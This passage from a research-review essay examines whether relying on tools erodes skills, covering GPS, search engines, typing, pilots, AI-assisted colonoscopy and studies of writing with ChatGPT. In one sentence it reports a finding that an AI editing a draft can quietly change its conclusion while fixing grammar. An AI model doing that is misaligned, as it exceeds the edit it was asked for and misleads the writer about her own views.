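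Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use did slightly worse after the paths in one maze were paired differently. They also noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps of the other maze. The correlations were between -0.20 and -0.26, where 0 means no relationship and -1 a perfect inverse one, so GPS use could account for at most about 7% of the differences between people on any of these measures. GPS use had no clear relationship with six of the 11 measures, including how quickly people learned either maze.

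About three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of the 50. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on some measures, with a correlation of -0.68 on one trial that paired the paths differently. But with only 13 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from -0.10 to -0.91. The trial that had shown a link with GPS use among the original 50 showed none this time.

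People who are bad at finding their way might simply use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this because the heavy users didn't rate their own sense of direction any lower. But self-ratings were a poor check in their data. People who rated themselves higher did no better in one maze and did worse in the other once the paths were paired differently, so heavy users could be bad navigators without knowing it.

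Later research hasn't settled the question. Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS use and navigation ability*, reviewed the available studies and concluded that using GPS can harm people's knowledge of their surroundings and sense of direction but has little effect on how well they find their way. They rated 69% of the studies as having a moderate to high risk of bias. The associations were very weak, according to PsyPost's *Use of GPS might reduce environmental knowledge and sense of direction*. Kelly and Burkell, who use navigation as a warning about AI, quote the same review's statement that poor navigators use GPS more and then get worse.

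How people use GPS may matter as well. *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses* (2024), another paper by Miola's team, reported that people who used GPS to orient themselves, rather than only to reach a destination, scored higher on a map task. These people also said they depended on GPS more. The link with map scores may well arise because people who like maps look at them more often.

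So a skill probably did fade here, though not by much, and most people have a phone with them whenever they would need it.

### Search engines and saved files

A 2011 study in *Science* by the psychologists Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner made many people worry about what Google was doing to their memories. In one experiment, people typed trivia statements into a computer. Half believed the computer would save the statements, and half believed it would erase them. Those who expected the statements to be erased remembered more of them. In another experiment, people remembered which folder a statement was in better than they remembered the statement itself.

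In 2018 a team led by the economist Colin Camerer tried to repeat 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, including one from Sparrow's paper, which did not replicate. In that experiment, hard trivia questions had seemed to make people think about computers, so that they took longer to name the color in which a word like "Google" was printed. The failure is weak evidence about whether people forget what they have saved, which the paper tested separately, but some people have dismissed the whole paper because of it. Schooler and Storm tested the effect of saving directly in 2021 and found that people remember saved information less well when they have reason to trust the computer to save it.

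A 2024 meta-analysis by Gong and Yang found that heavy internet searching had an overall effect on memory, and that the effect was weaker in people who already knew more. It combined very different kinds of studies, including questionnaires, so the average effect is hard to interpret.

Saving information can also help people remember new information. In Storm and Stone (2015), people who saved one list of words on a computer before studying a second remembered more of the second. The benefit disappeared when the computer didn't save reliably. This is some of the best experimental support for the idea that handing work to a tool frees the mind, although the benefit was only in remembering another list of words.

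The same thing happens away from the internet. Frankel describes a 2018 study in which museum visitors who photographed objects were worse at remembering them afterward. She also describes a 2019 University of Waterloo experiment in which people typed a list of words to help them remember it, and the researchers secretly added a word to it. People were highly confident that the extra word had been there all along.

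That experiment should interest anyone who lets AI edit a draft, because Abdulhai and colleagues found that a model can change a conclusion while fixing the grammar. A writer who has stored her opinions in a file may later read the changed sentence and take it for her own.

None of these studies shows that anyone's memory got worse. People who expect to look something up later put less effort into remembering it, but they could presumably still learn a list of words if they had to. The same may be true of someone who can't remember the essay an AI wrote for her.

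### Word processors, keyboards and Chinese characters

Earlier writing tools are closer to AI drafting because they changed how people write. In the 1980s, researchers worried that word processors discouraged planning. In a 1989 study, Christina Haas had people think aloud as they wrote with a pen, on a computer or with both. On the computer they planned less, particularly before they started, and a larger share of their planning was about what to write next rather than what they wanted to say overall.

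In a 2003 meta-analysis of school studies, Amie Goldberg, Michael Russell and Abigail Cook found that students who wrote on computers produced longer texts (d = 0.50) and better ones (d = 0.41) than students who wrote by hand. Planning less at the outset may matter less when the text is easy to change later. The student with the free-bus essay would have found it much harder to cut her opening paragraph on a typewriter. But the students were using computers when their writing was measured, so these results show how well they wrote with the tool. A word processor also leaves all the composing to the writer.

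Note-taking is a better test of what happens when a tool lets people skip some thinking. People write by hand too slowly to take down a whole lecture, so they have to choose what matters and put it in fewer words. A fast typist can copy most of it without doing either. Pam Mueller and Daniel Oppenheimer reported in 2014 that students who took notes on laptops copied more of a lecture word for word, and did worse on conceptual questions about it, than students who wrote by hand. Telling the laptop users not to copy didn't solve the problem.

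Many teachers banned laptops after reading about this 2014 study, but it hasn't held up very well. Heather Urry and colleagues repeated its first experiment with 142 students in 2021. The laptop users again wrote more and copied more, but they did about as well on the test as the students who wrote by hand. Combining these data with those of similar experiments also showed no clear advantage for handwriting. A 2024 meta-analysis by Abraham Flanigan and colleagues, which included studies where students could review their notes, found an advantage for handwriting of about 0.25 standard deviations. Students who type copy more and may learn a little less, but copying more did not hurt them nearly as much as the 2014 study suggested.

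Writing Chinese characters by hand is the clearest example of a writing skill that faded. Most people in mainland China type by spelling out a word's sound in Latin letters and picking the right characters from a list. This only requires them to recognize the characters, while writing by hand requires remembering every stroke. Many people find that they can no longer write characters they read easily, which Chinese speakers describe with a phrase that means "pick up the pen, forget the character." When Chinese television began a dictation contest in 2013, most adults in the studio audience failed to write the word for "toad."

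It isn't certain how much typing is to blame for people forgetting how to write Chinese characters. In a 1991 essay, the linguist David Moser described asking three doctoral students in the Chinese department at Peking University how to write the character for "sneeze." None of them could, though most Chinese people had not yet typed on a computer. Writing thousands of characters from memory is hard, and people forget rare ones even without typing.

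A larger worry is that typing might affect reading. In 2013, Li Hai Tan and colleagues tested thousands of primary school children in three Chinese cities and found that those who spent more time typing characters by sound tended to read worse, while those who spent more time writing by hand tended to read better. The same pattern might appear if some children played on a computer instead of doing homework, so the study can't show whether typing or handwriting caused the differences in reading.

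People in China who type every day read and choose characters all the time, but this doesn't keep up their ability to write them by hand. Few adults seem to suffer from forgetting how to write "toad," since they can type it. A student who reads and approves AI-written essays all year gets plenty of practice at recognizing a good argument. The Chinese example gives some reason to doubt that this will keep her able to make one, although remembering strokes is a very different skill.

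### Pilots and endoscopists

The tools so far took over skills that most people can do without. But in some jobs, a machine does the work and people have to be ready to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* that an operator who only watches a machine loses practice, yet has to step in when something has gone wrong, which is when she needs the most skill.

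Airline pilots are the standard example. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. One of the pilots kept pulling the nose up until the plane stalled, and all 228 people on board died. In 2013 the American aviation regulator urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often.

In a 2014 study of which skills pilots lose, Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gave them routine and unusual situations with different amounts of automation. The pilots, including those who said they rarely practiced, could still control the plane by hand and read their instruments fairly well. They had much more trouble with the thinking that goes with flying by hand, such as keeping track of where the plane was without a map display, working out what to do next and recognizing that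 an instrument had failed. Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots may keep these skills better if they follow the flight closely while the automation is flying.

Casner tested only sixteen pilots and had no record of how they flew before they used automation. But the finding is surprising enough to take seriously, since one might expect a pilot's manual skills to fade before her judgment.

The first widely reported case of experienced professionals doing worse after using AI comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Four Polish centers introduced such a system at the end of 2021 and used it for only some patients. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared the colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before the system arrived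 and in the three months after.

Before the AI system arrived, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopy patients. Afterward, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as a reason to fear that AI can erode existing skills.

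The study was observational, though. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for three months, so anything else that changed around the end of 2021 could have caused the drop. For example, the centers got busier, and tired or hurried doctors miss more. The centers did 795 colonoscopies in the first three months and 1,382 in the next three, counting those with AI.

Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI, although most trials find that these systems help doctors find more. Either the doctors had become so much less attentive that the AI couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. If the patients differed, lost skill doesn't explain all of the 6-point drop. A convincing test would compare the same doctors with a control group that never used AI, and would check whether their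 detection rates recovered after a few months without it.

Even if the true loss is half as large, it matters more than forgetting how to write "toad," because the doctor still needs the skill whenever the system is unavailable or fails to mark something. Neither the patient nor the doctor can tell when the doctor has missed an adenoma, so the loss came to light only because researchers counted how often doctors found them.

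### How far this carries over to an argument

None of these tools composes an argument, so they are only loosely comparable to AI drafting, some less so than others. Learning the strokes of a character is mostly memorization. Keeping track of an airplane's position is more like keeping track of an essay, because both require holding a changing situation in mind and noticing when something doesn't fit.

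The findings on pilots suggest that a practiced writer who hands her drafting to AI will probably still be able to write a decent sentence years later, just as the pilots could still steer. She might have more trouble holding a long argument together, remembering what she has already conceded and noticing when one paragraph contradicts another. If Casner and colleagues are right about how pilots keep their skills, she could protect these abilities by following the argument closely while the AI writes it. That is hard to do with a finished draft, according to Kim and Mei.

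A writer who relies on AI may also be slow to notice a decline in her reasoning. Someone who can't divide 48 by 6 knows it at once, and so does a driver who gets lost. But a weak argument looks much like a strong one to the person who made it, so a writer, like a doctor who misses an adenoma, may not notice her mistake. Her readers might point it out, but if AI has polished the prose, they may not see it either.

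How much it matters to lose a skill depends on what else people need it for. People could let their arithmetic slip because they seldom needed it except to get answers, which a calculator gives them. The exceptions were students who needed it to learn statistics. The need to compose arguments is more like those students' need for arithmetic if, as Kelly and Burkell argue, people have to be able to think critically before they can judge an AI's work. But nobody knows how much that judgment depends on continuing to write drafts.

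Most of the reassuring evidence comes from calculator studies in classrooms where children also learned to do sums by hand. The equivalent for writing would be students who use ChatGPT but also regularly draft their own essays. Students who have it write every essay from the age of fourteen are more like third graders who use a calculator for every answer before they know their multiplication tables, and no one has followed such children for years to see what they can do.

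## What happens in the writer while AI drafts

People who argue against outsourcing writing to AI assume that letting it draft deprives writers of the exercise that drafting gives. Researchers can check this without following anyone for years, by recording what people do while they write, asking them how hard the work was, and testing what they remember of their essays a few minutes later.

### The MIT experiment

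In June 2025, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* described the experiment behind most of the headlines about chatbots and the brain. Nataliya Kosmyna, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab, and her colleagues randomly assigned 54 adults, mostly students from five universities around Boston, to three groups of 18. One group could use only ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o. Another could use any website except a chatbot, with Google's AI answers turned off. The third group had no tools.

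Each person came in for three sessions during the four-month study. In every session they chose one of three questions from old SATs, such as "Should we always think before we speak?", and had 20 minutes to write an essay. They wore a cap with 32 electrodes that recorded their brains' electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). Afterward an interviewer asked them, among other things, to quote a sentence from the essay without looking and to say how much of the essay was theirs.

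People in the ChatGPT group used it for different parts of the work. One said that ChatGPT had checked the grammar "but everything else came from the brain." Three used it only for translation. By the third session, though, most of the group was pasting in text with little editing. The group's results therefore average over people whom Kim and Mei would put in different categories.

Teachers graded the essays without knowing which group had written each one, and an AI system built by the researchers graded them too. The teachers noticed that many essays shared a structure and approach, and they were more skeptical of the essays' originality than the AI judge was. But on the question of whether a perfect society is possible, they gave the ChatGPT group high marks for structure and mostly gave the group without tools average marks or worse. The original abstract's claim that the ChatGPT group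 did worse "at all levels: neural, linguistic, scoring" is too sweeping for grades this mixed.

### Quoting one's own essay

In the first session, 15 of the 18 people who used ChatGPT couldn't quote anything from the essay they had just finished, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. The ChatGPT users were 7.5 times as likely to fail (an odds ratio of 40). The other three ChatGPT users offered a quotation, but none got it right.

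The gap shrank quickly. From the second session on, everyone knew that the interviewer would ask for a quotation.

| Out of 18 people in each group | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no correct quotation: ChatGPT | 18 | 4 | 6 |
| Gave no correct quotation: search engine | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Gave no correct quotation: no tools | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Said the essay was fully theirs: ChatGPT | 9 | 14 | 12 |
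| Said the essay was fully theirs: search engine | 6 | 14 | 17 |
| Said the essay was fully theirs: no tools | 16 | 17 | 18 |

In the third session, six ChatGPT users could not recall a sentence, compared with two people in each of the other groups. If ChatGPT made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large between two groups of 18 nearly a quarter of the time. The dramatic result comes from the one session in which nobody expected the question. Most ChatGPT users could remember a sentence once they had a reason to. One complained in the second session that "long sentences make it hard to memorize," which suggests some people were preparing for the interview.

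The first session's result is still probably real, because psychologists have known for decades that people remember what they produce better than what they read. In a 1978 study by Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf, people who completed a word from a clue and its first letter remembered it better than people who read the whole word. A student who pastes in a paragraph from ChatGPT has mostly read it, so they will probably remember it less well than one they wrote themselves.

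It's less clear what forgetting a sentence shows about thinking. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Commentary on Kosmyna, N., Hauptmann, E., et al.*, point out that ChatGPT's sentences may be more complex and therefore harder to recite. They also doubt that reciting one sentence measures learning, since people can understand an argument without remembering how they worded it. The interviewers asked everyone to summarize the main points of their essays, which would have been a better test, but the original paper doesn't report how well people did.

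Stanković and colleagues also point out that people who used a search engine remembered their essays as well as people with no tools. Kosmyna and colleagues argue that mental engagement falls as outside help increases, so the search group should have remembered less. I think this is a problem for the idea that any help does some harm, but not for the worry about AI drafting, because people who searched the web still had to write their own sentences. Whether someone can quote an essay seems to depend on whether she composed it.

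The answers about ownership are hard to interpret. In the first session, more people in the ChatGPT group than in the search group said the essay was entirely theirs, but three ChatGPT users said that none of it was, and nobody in the other groups did. Kosmyna and colleagues take the ChatGPT group's answers as a sign of a weaker sense of "cognitive agency," the feeling of being the one who did the thinking. Stanković and colleagues reply that people may simply have been describing who wrote what. A student who pastes in half of her essay and says that half of it is hers is reporting accurately.

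In the first session, 17 of the 18 ChatGPT users were satisfied with their essays, compared with 15 of the people who had no tools. The paper nevertheless concludes that the group without tools reported higher satisfaction.

### What EEG can and can't show

When large numbers of brain cells fire in rhythm, they produce tiny voltages that electrodes on the scalp can pick up. Each electrode records the combined activity of a wide area. Researchers sort the signal by how many times it rises and falls each second, calling it theta at four to eight, alpha at eight to 12 and beta at 12 to 30. Stronger theta activity at the front of the head often accompanies tasks that rely heavily on working memory, and alpha activity often accompanies tasks that involve coming up with ideas.

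Kosmyna and colleagues measured connectivity, a statistical relationship between the signals at two electrodes. If the signal at the back of someone's head regularly changes a fraction of a second before the signal above her forehead, the first helps predict the second, and the researchers would count this as a connection running from back to front. They can't observe a message passing between the two areas, and a third area that influences both could produce the same pattern.

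Overall connectivity was strongest in the group without tools, weaker in the search group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. In the slower waves, the ChatGPT group's total connectivity was up to 55% lower than the no-tools group's. But in the theta range, 65 connections were stronger in people without tools and 29 were stronger in ChatGPT users, although this conflicts with a statement in the paper that ChatGPT users had no stronger theta connections.

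These results are good evidence that brain activity differed between the groups, which isn't surprising, because they spent their time differently. Someone writing alone composes and types for most of the 20 minutes, while someone using ChatGPT also reads, waits and pastes. Kosmyna and colleagues suggest that the beta waves may partly reflect planning hand movements for typing.

EEG can't show whether someone is thinking well. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* (2025), Kosmyna says that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, since it can mean that a person is more deeply engaged, but also that they are thinking inefficiently or are overloaded. Kosmyna's paper interprets the weaker connectivity of ChatGPT users, compared with people writing alone, as less engagement. But when the ChatGPT group's own connectivity fell in the third session, the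 paper suggests that their brains had become more efficient at a familiar task. Either interpretation could be true, but the recordings can't show which.

Other writers have sometimes missed this distinction. *The extended hollowed mind*, a review of research on AI and learning, notes that weaker theta waves during AI use could be a sign of efficiency or of less effort. But it describes the MIT result as a drop of up to 55% in "cortical activity." Kosmyna and colleagues reported how closely the signals at different electrodes were related, and left the strength of the brain waves for later work.

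### Too many tests and too few people

The 32 electrodes form 1,024 possible pairs, counting both directions and each electrode's pairing with itself. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests at a time. A test at the usual threshold gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no real effect, so 1,000 such tests would produce about 50. Researchers therefore tighten the threshold when they run many tests. Kosmyna and colleagues write that they did so "when multiple comparisons were involved," but Stanković and colleagues couldn't work out which results this covered or how strict the correction was.

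False positives probably don't explain the whole pattern, because they should favor each group about equally often. In the delta range, the slowest brain waves, 78 connections were stronger in people who wrote without tools and only 31 were stronger in ChatGPT users. But neighboring electrodes pick up much of the same activity, so these connections aren't all independent evidence. The two groups probably did differ, but nobody can say with much confidence by how much.

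Stanković and colleagues also calculated that a study with this design would need about 159 people, roughly three times as many as took part, to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Many researchers accept an 80% chance, which would take about 100 people, still far more than the study had. The small sample matters less for the first session's quotations, where the gap between groups was so large that 18 people per group were enough. It matters a great deal for the brain recordings, and most of all for the fourth session, the only one that could show a lasting effect of using ChatGPT.

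### The fourth session

Eighteen of the 54 people came back for an extra $50, and the researchers swapped their tools without warning. Nine who had used ChatGPT now wrote alone, and nine who had written alone now used ChatGPT. Each person chose from the questions they had answered in earlier sessions.

The former ChatGPT users had weaker alpha and beta connectivity than the group without tools had in its second and third sessions. Kosmyna and colleagues suggest that the former users had become used to the AI's support and so used less of their own capacity to plan and reason.

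That comparison is between different people at different stages. The former ChatGPT users were writing alone for the first time in the study. The group without tools also had low connectivity in its first session, and it jumped in the second. When the researchers compared each group's first solo essays, the former ChatGPT users had stronger connectivity, though they had the advantage of knowing the topic and having worn the cap three times before. To separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effects of practice, the researchers needed a group that wrote alone in all four sessions and returned to an old topic in the last one. Stanković and colleagues recommend a control group of this kind. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, similarly told Scientific American that rewriting an old essay may draw on different mental resources from writing about something new.

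The people who switched to ChatGPT had higher connectivity than the original ChatGPT group had in any of its three sessions, which is also hard to explain if using the program simply reduces engagement. Kosmyna and colleagues suggest that people engage more when they use AI after first working on a topic alone. These writers asked ChatGPT for information about three times as often as people had in the earlier sessions, and they had their own essays to compare with its answers. This fits the view that the effect depends on how people use the program, but the evidence is weak because the group had only nine people.

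The most serious problem is that the results and discussion sections are inconsistent about who couldn't quote their essays. In the results section, seven of the nine people now using ChatGPT couldn't, compared with one of the nine now writing alone. In the discussion, the people who couldn't are those who used to use ChatGPT and had just written without it.

The results and discussion sections give opposite findings. If the results section is right, the fourth session shows the same pattern as the first. People can't quote what ChatGPT wrote for them, but former users remember their essays as well as anyone once they write for themselves, which would be evidence against a lasting effect. If the discussion is right, three sessions with ChatGPT left people worse at remembering an essay they had written alone, which would be alarming.

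Other parts of the paper don't settle it. The abstract reports higher recall for the people who switched *to* ChatGPT, which agrees with the discussion. The interview summary attributes the accurate quotations to a group that recognized all of its old essay questions, a description that also fits the people who had first written alone. But the results section consistently names the groups by the tool they used that day. Stanković and colleagues noticed the contradiction, and only the original interview records could resolve it.

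### Cognitive debt

Kosmyna and colleagues think they are seeing a condition they call "cognitive debt". They write that people who repeatedly rely on AI save mental effort now but later do less critical inquiry, are less creative and are more vulnerable to manipulation. The study didn't test for any of these later effects.

Their main evidence, apart from the brain recordings, is that former ChatGPT users kept returning to a narrow set of ideas and phrases in the fourth session. One example is the phrase "before speaking," which the ChatGPT group had used in the second session. The essay question was whether we should always think before we speak, so a writer could easily have come up with the phrase without ChatGPT.

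The word "debt" also suggests something that builds up, but these people wrote only three short essays with ChatGPT, for about an hour in total. Using an ability less for an hour can't have weakened it much, and the study couldn't have detected a decline anyway because it never measured how well people wrote alone before they started.

In their *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* (2025), Kosmyna and Hauptmann ask journalists not to use words like "brain rot," "damage" and "dumb," or to say that language models make people stop thinking. They have also softened their own language. The original abstract referred to "a likely decrease in learning skills." The abstract on the project's website, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and Hauptmann, 2025), describes the study as preliminary and recommends only that researchers explore "any potential changes in learning skills," but it keeps the claim that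 ChatGPT users did worse at every level.

The two researchers said in the FAQ that peer review had begun and could take up to two years. In 2026, the Media Lab told Refractor, for its article *Are Chatbots Eroding Our Thinking Abilities?*, that it doesn't give interviews about research that has not been peer-reviewed or formally published, including the ChatGPT study. Kosmyna and colleagues don't seem to have replied publicly to Stanković's criticisms, and no one seems to have published a replication.

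A larger experiment may serve some of the same purposes. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance* is the published plan for a trial that randomly assigns college students to write with or without generative AI. Each student works alone in a soundproofed room on an essay task adapted from the GRE, the American admissions test for graduate school. According to Refractor, the trial will have 160 students and will track their eye movements and brain activity. People's pupils tend to widen when they work harder, so eye tracking should give a second measure of effort to compare with the brain recordings. The researchers published their methods and main outcomes in advance, which will leave them less room to choose favorable results afterward.

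### Does AI make writing less work?

The MIT experiment gives the impression that writing with AI takes less effort, but studies that follow the writing process in more detail suggest that this depends on the writer and the conditions.

In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) asked 24 students to write at least 300 words on whether colleges should encourage students to study what interests them or what leads to jobs. They randomly assigned the students to three groups of eight. The first group had no AI. The second could send a chatbot (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) up to three requests, and it gave them short, general guidance. The third could use the same chatbot as much as they liked.

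Students with more access to AI took longer on average. The group without AI took 22.5 minutes, the group with limited access 27.8 and the group with unlimited access 30.4. Six of the eight students with unlimited access began writing by themselves and used the chatbot later. Two writing consultants graded the essays, and the groups' scores were too close to tell apart.

About 35% of the requests from students with limited access were for major revisions and 20% were for small ones, such as finding a synonym. Among students with unlimited access, 36% of requests were for small revisions. Five of the eight students with limited access would have submitted the essay as their own independent work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access.

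Christenson and colleagues conclude that teachers might do better to restrict AI than to ban it. They may be right, but their evidence is a difference of three students. The limited chatbot also answered fewer requests than the unlimited one, gave shorter answers and had instructions to encourage students to develop their own ideas. If the restriction did help, any of these differences could be the reason.

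The time limit may partly explain why these students behaved so differently from the participants in Boston who pasted in ChatGPT's text. Kosmyna's participants had 20 minutes, and some said they turned to ChatGPT because they were running out of time, while Christenson's students could finish at their own pace. Stanković and colleagues also suspect that time pressure made people in Boston rely on the tools more than they normally would. If so, a student who usually writes with the chatbot might let it do the writing when a deadline is close.

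Writers also differ sharply in how much they use AI under the same conditions. In the study by Poquet and colleagues, all 97 students had the same task and the same chatbot, but 12 never used it. On average, students wrote 66% of the sentences in their essays themselves, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points. Because a share can only lie between 0 and 100%, a spread that wide means that most students must have written either nearly all of their essay or almost none of it. An average for "students with AI" therefore describes very few of them.

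The students sent 564 requests. In 132 of them, the most common kind, they asked the chatbot to generate text, and in only 40 they asked it to evaluate something they had pasted in. Asking for the weaknesses in one's own draft, which Kim and Mei consider the most valuable use, therefore made up at most 7% of requests. The students were paid 20 euros for an hour's work and had no special reason to improve as writers, so they might behave differently in a course they cared about.

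AI can also add new kinds of work. *Cognitive load scale for AI-assisted L2 writing*, a paper on people writing in a second language, lists three. The writer has to think of a request and refine it when the answer isn't what she wanted, check the answer for invented facts, bias and unsuitable style, and combine the AI's text with her own. A 2026 study from Iowa State University likewise found that writing with AI raises the mental demands on the writer. In a 2025 study by Microsoft researchers and colleagues, the 319 knowledge workers surveyed often reported spending less effort on finding information and producing text, and more on verifying and adapting what the AI gave them.

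Two students can have opposite experiences with the same AI program. One accepts its first answer and finishes early, while the other checks every claim and works harder than if she had written alone. Reports that AI makes writing easier and reports that it makes it harder may both be accurate.

But hard work doesn't necessarily teach writing. A student who rewords her request five times until ChatGPT produces a usable paragraph on bus fares has worked mostly on getting a program to do what she wants. If she notices that the paragraph assumes every new rider used to drive, she has practiced judging an argument, but she still hasn't practiced building one. Under Bjork and Bjork's distinction, a difficulty helps people learn a skill only if overcoming it exercises that skill. Researchers who measure effort with a questionnaire or EEG will usually miss whether it does. They would learn more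 by dividing the task into stages and examining what the writer does in each, which Kosmyna and colleagues didn't do and list among their study's limitations.

### Learning from a summary before writing

Some students try to avoid the problem by letting AI do the reading and doing all the writing themselves. If composing is what matters, they should lose nothing.

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun tested something close to this in a 2025 paper with seven experiments and more than 10,000 participants. In one, people learned how to plant a vegetable garden from either ChatGPT's summaries or ordinary Google links, then wrote advice for a friend in their own words. Those who had learned from ChatGPT felt less invested in their advice, and what they wrote was shorter, contained fewer facts and was more like everyone else's. People who read this advice were less likely to say they would follow it.

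To test whether the difference came from the information each group had read, Melumad and Yun gave both groups the same core facts. The people who had read a summary still wrote shallower advice. Adding live web links to the summaries didn't solve the problem either. Melumad and Yun think people learn more deeply when they have to open several sources, compare them and work out for themselves how the information fits together.

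With this many participants, even small differences show up reliably, so the results don't mean that everyone who reads a summary writes poor advice. Most people also had little at stake in a stranger's vegetable garden. But an earlier experiment had a similar result. Matthias Stadler and his colleagues asked 91 German students to research whether the nanoparticles in sunscreen are safe, using either ChatGPT or Google, and then to write a recommendation. The ChatGPT users found the task easier but justified their recommendations less well. Stadler told Refractor that they "gave surprisingly bad answers." He compared chatbots to fast food, which is better than nothing for a hungry person but bad to live on.

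These experiments measured what people had to say about a subject they had just looked up, not whether they had become worse at writing or reasoning. They suggest that some of the thinking in an essay happens before the first sentence is written. The student with the free-bus essay discovered her mistake by writing a sentence, but she corrected it by looking for a survey of how new riders used to travel. If she had asked ChatGPT to summarize the research on free buses, she might have learned in ten seconds that most new riders used to walk, but she might have written less about it and would have missed the rest of the survey.

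## What people can do once the AI is taken away

To find out whether writing with ChatGPT is making a student a better or a worse writer, researchers have to take the program away and give her something new to do. Brain recordings and quotation tests can't show this. A few researchers have run such experiments with writing, and more have with fractions, reading and computer code. In most of these experiments, people had the AI for less than an hour. Some of them then did better than people who had worked alone, and others did worse.

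### Cover letters

Lira and colleagues ran the largest experiments on writing, with several thousand adults recruited online. Everyone first spent two minutes improving a badly written cover letter. They then took a short lesson on five rules for professional writing, such as "Less is more" and "Make reading easy." The researchers randomly assigned them to different kinds of practice after the lesson. At the end, everyone had seven minutes to rewrite another bad letter without AI, on a page that blocked copying and pasting.

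In Study 2, which had 2,238 participants, one group practiced with an AI tool that instantly rewrote a letter according to the five rules. Another group practiced alone, and a third skipped the practice. The AI group typed about a quarter as much as those who practiced alone and reported putting in less effort, but they wrote better letters on the test, by 0.38 standard deviations. Among those who came back a day later, the gap was 0.41. When the researchers described the experiment to 150 other people, 65% ranked practicing alone above practicing with AI.

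In Study 2, people who had practiced alone did no better a day later than people who hadn't practiced at all (d = 0.05). They had spent about four minutes on one letter and received only one suggestion afterward. So AI outperformed an exercise that had almost no effect, and a writing course with months of drafts and comments would be harder to outperform.

Study 3 came closer to that. Its 2,997 participants each rewrote a letter alone, then improved it the next day with the AI tool, with Google, or with comments and a revision from a professional editor. The 49 editors had an average of 25 years' experience. On the final test, the AI group scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than the editor group and 0.46 higher than the Google group.

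The AI group's advantage over the editor group depends on how one judges the letters. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored them on the same five rules that Lira and colleagues had designed the AI tool to apply. Its scores agreed with those of two human raters about as well as the two raters agreed with each other. When other people read pairs of letters and chose which applicant to interview, they picked applicants from the AI group and the editor group equally often.

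Study 4 suggests that AI helped by giving people an example to learn from. Some of its 2,003 participants only looked at a letter that AI had rewritten, without being able to edit it. They did as well on the test as the people who had practiced with the tool, and 0.37 standard deviations better than the people who had practiced alone, although they typed nothing and spent three minutes less. Kyun's beginners in English literature learned from model answers in much the same way.

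### Less effort, more learning

Lira and colleagues explain their results with a simple model. A person's skill at the end depends on her effort and on how much she learns from that effort, which they call the learning environment. Using AI lowers her effort, which should reduce what she learns, but it can also improve the learning environment.

An invented calculation shows how practicing with AI can teach someone more or less than practicing alone. Suppose a person gains one point of skill per minute when she practices writing letters alone, or ten points in ten minutes. With AI she works for only six minutes, but a good example letter doubles what she learns per minute, so she gains 12 points. In six minutes, she has to learn more than 1.67 points per minute to gain more than she would alone. If she glances at the same letter for one minute and submits it, she gains only two points.

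Repeated use could change the answer too. She learns from the first model letter what a short, clear paragraph looks like, but she learns very little from the twentieth. If by then she learns only half a point per minute, she gains three points in six minutes with AI, while someone working alone and still learning at the old rate gains ten. Lira and colleagues gave people AI only once and say the effects of repeated use are an open question.

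The task was also narrow. People had to improve a poor letter by applying rules they had just learned. The letter already contained the applicant's experience and reasons for applying, so nobody had to decide what to argue or discover that a claim was false. Most of this work was instrumental in Kim and Mei's sense. The experiments are good evidence that AI can teach adults to write more clearly. But 77% of the participants in Study 2 already had a college degree, and the experiments provide little evidence about whether a fourteen-year-old who uses AI will learn to construct an argument.

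### Essays

In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2024), Yizhou Fan and colleagues had 117 university students write an essay and revise it with help from ChatGPT, a human expert or a checklist, or with no extra help. The ChatGPT group improved their essays the most, but they didn't gain significantly more knowledge of the topic than the others and were no better at applying what they had learned to other contexts.

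The students who used ChatGPT also spent a smaller share of their time working out what the task required and judging their progress than those who had an expert or a checklist. Fan and colleagues call this "metacognitive laziness," meaning that students leave the AI to monitor their work. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) adds that students who hand over planning and checking may care less about the task because they feel less in control of it.

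The groups learned about the same amount, so the experiment doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone worse. But it was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. With about 29 students in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was at least about three quarters of a standard deviation, twice the size of Lira's effect.

A larger experiment with essays had a more encouraging result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. One group could use AI and the other only ordinary sources. Afterward everyone took a short test without any help. A week later, without advance notice, they took another test and wrote a second essay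 on the same topic, again without help.

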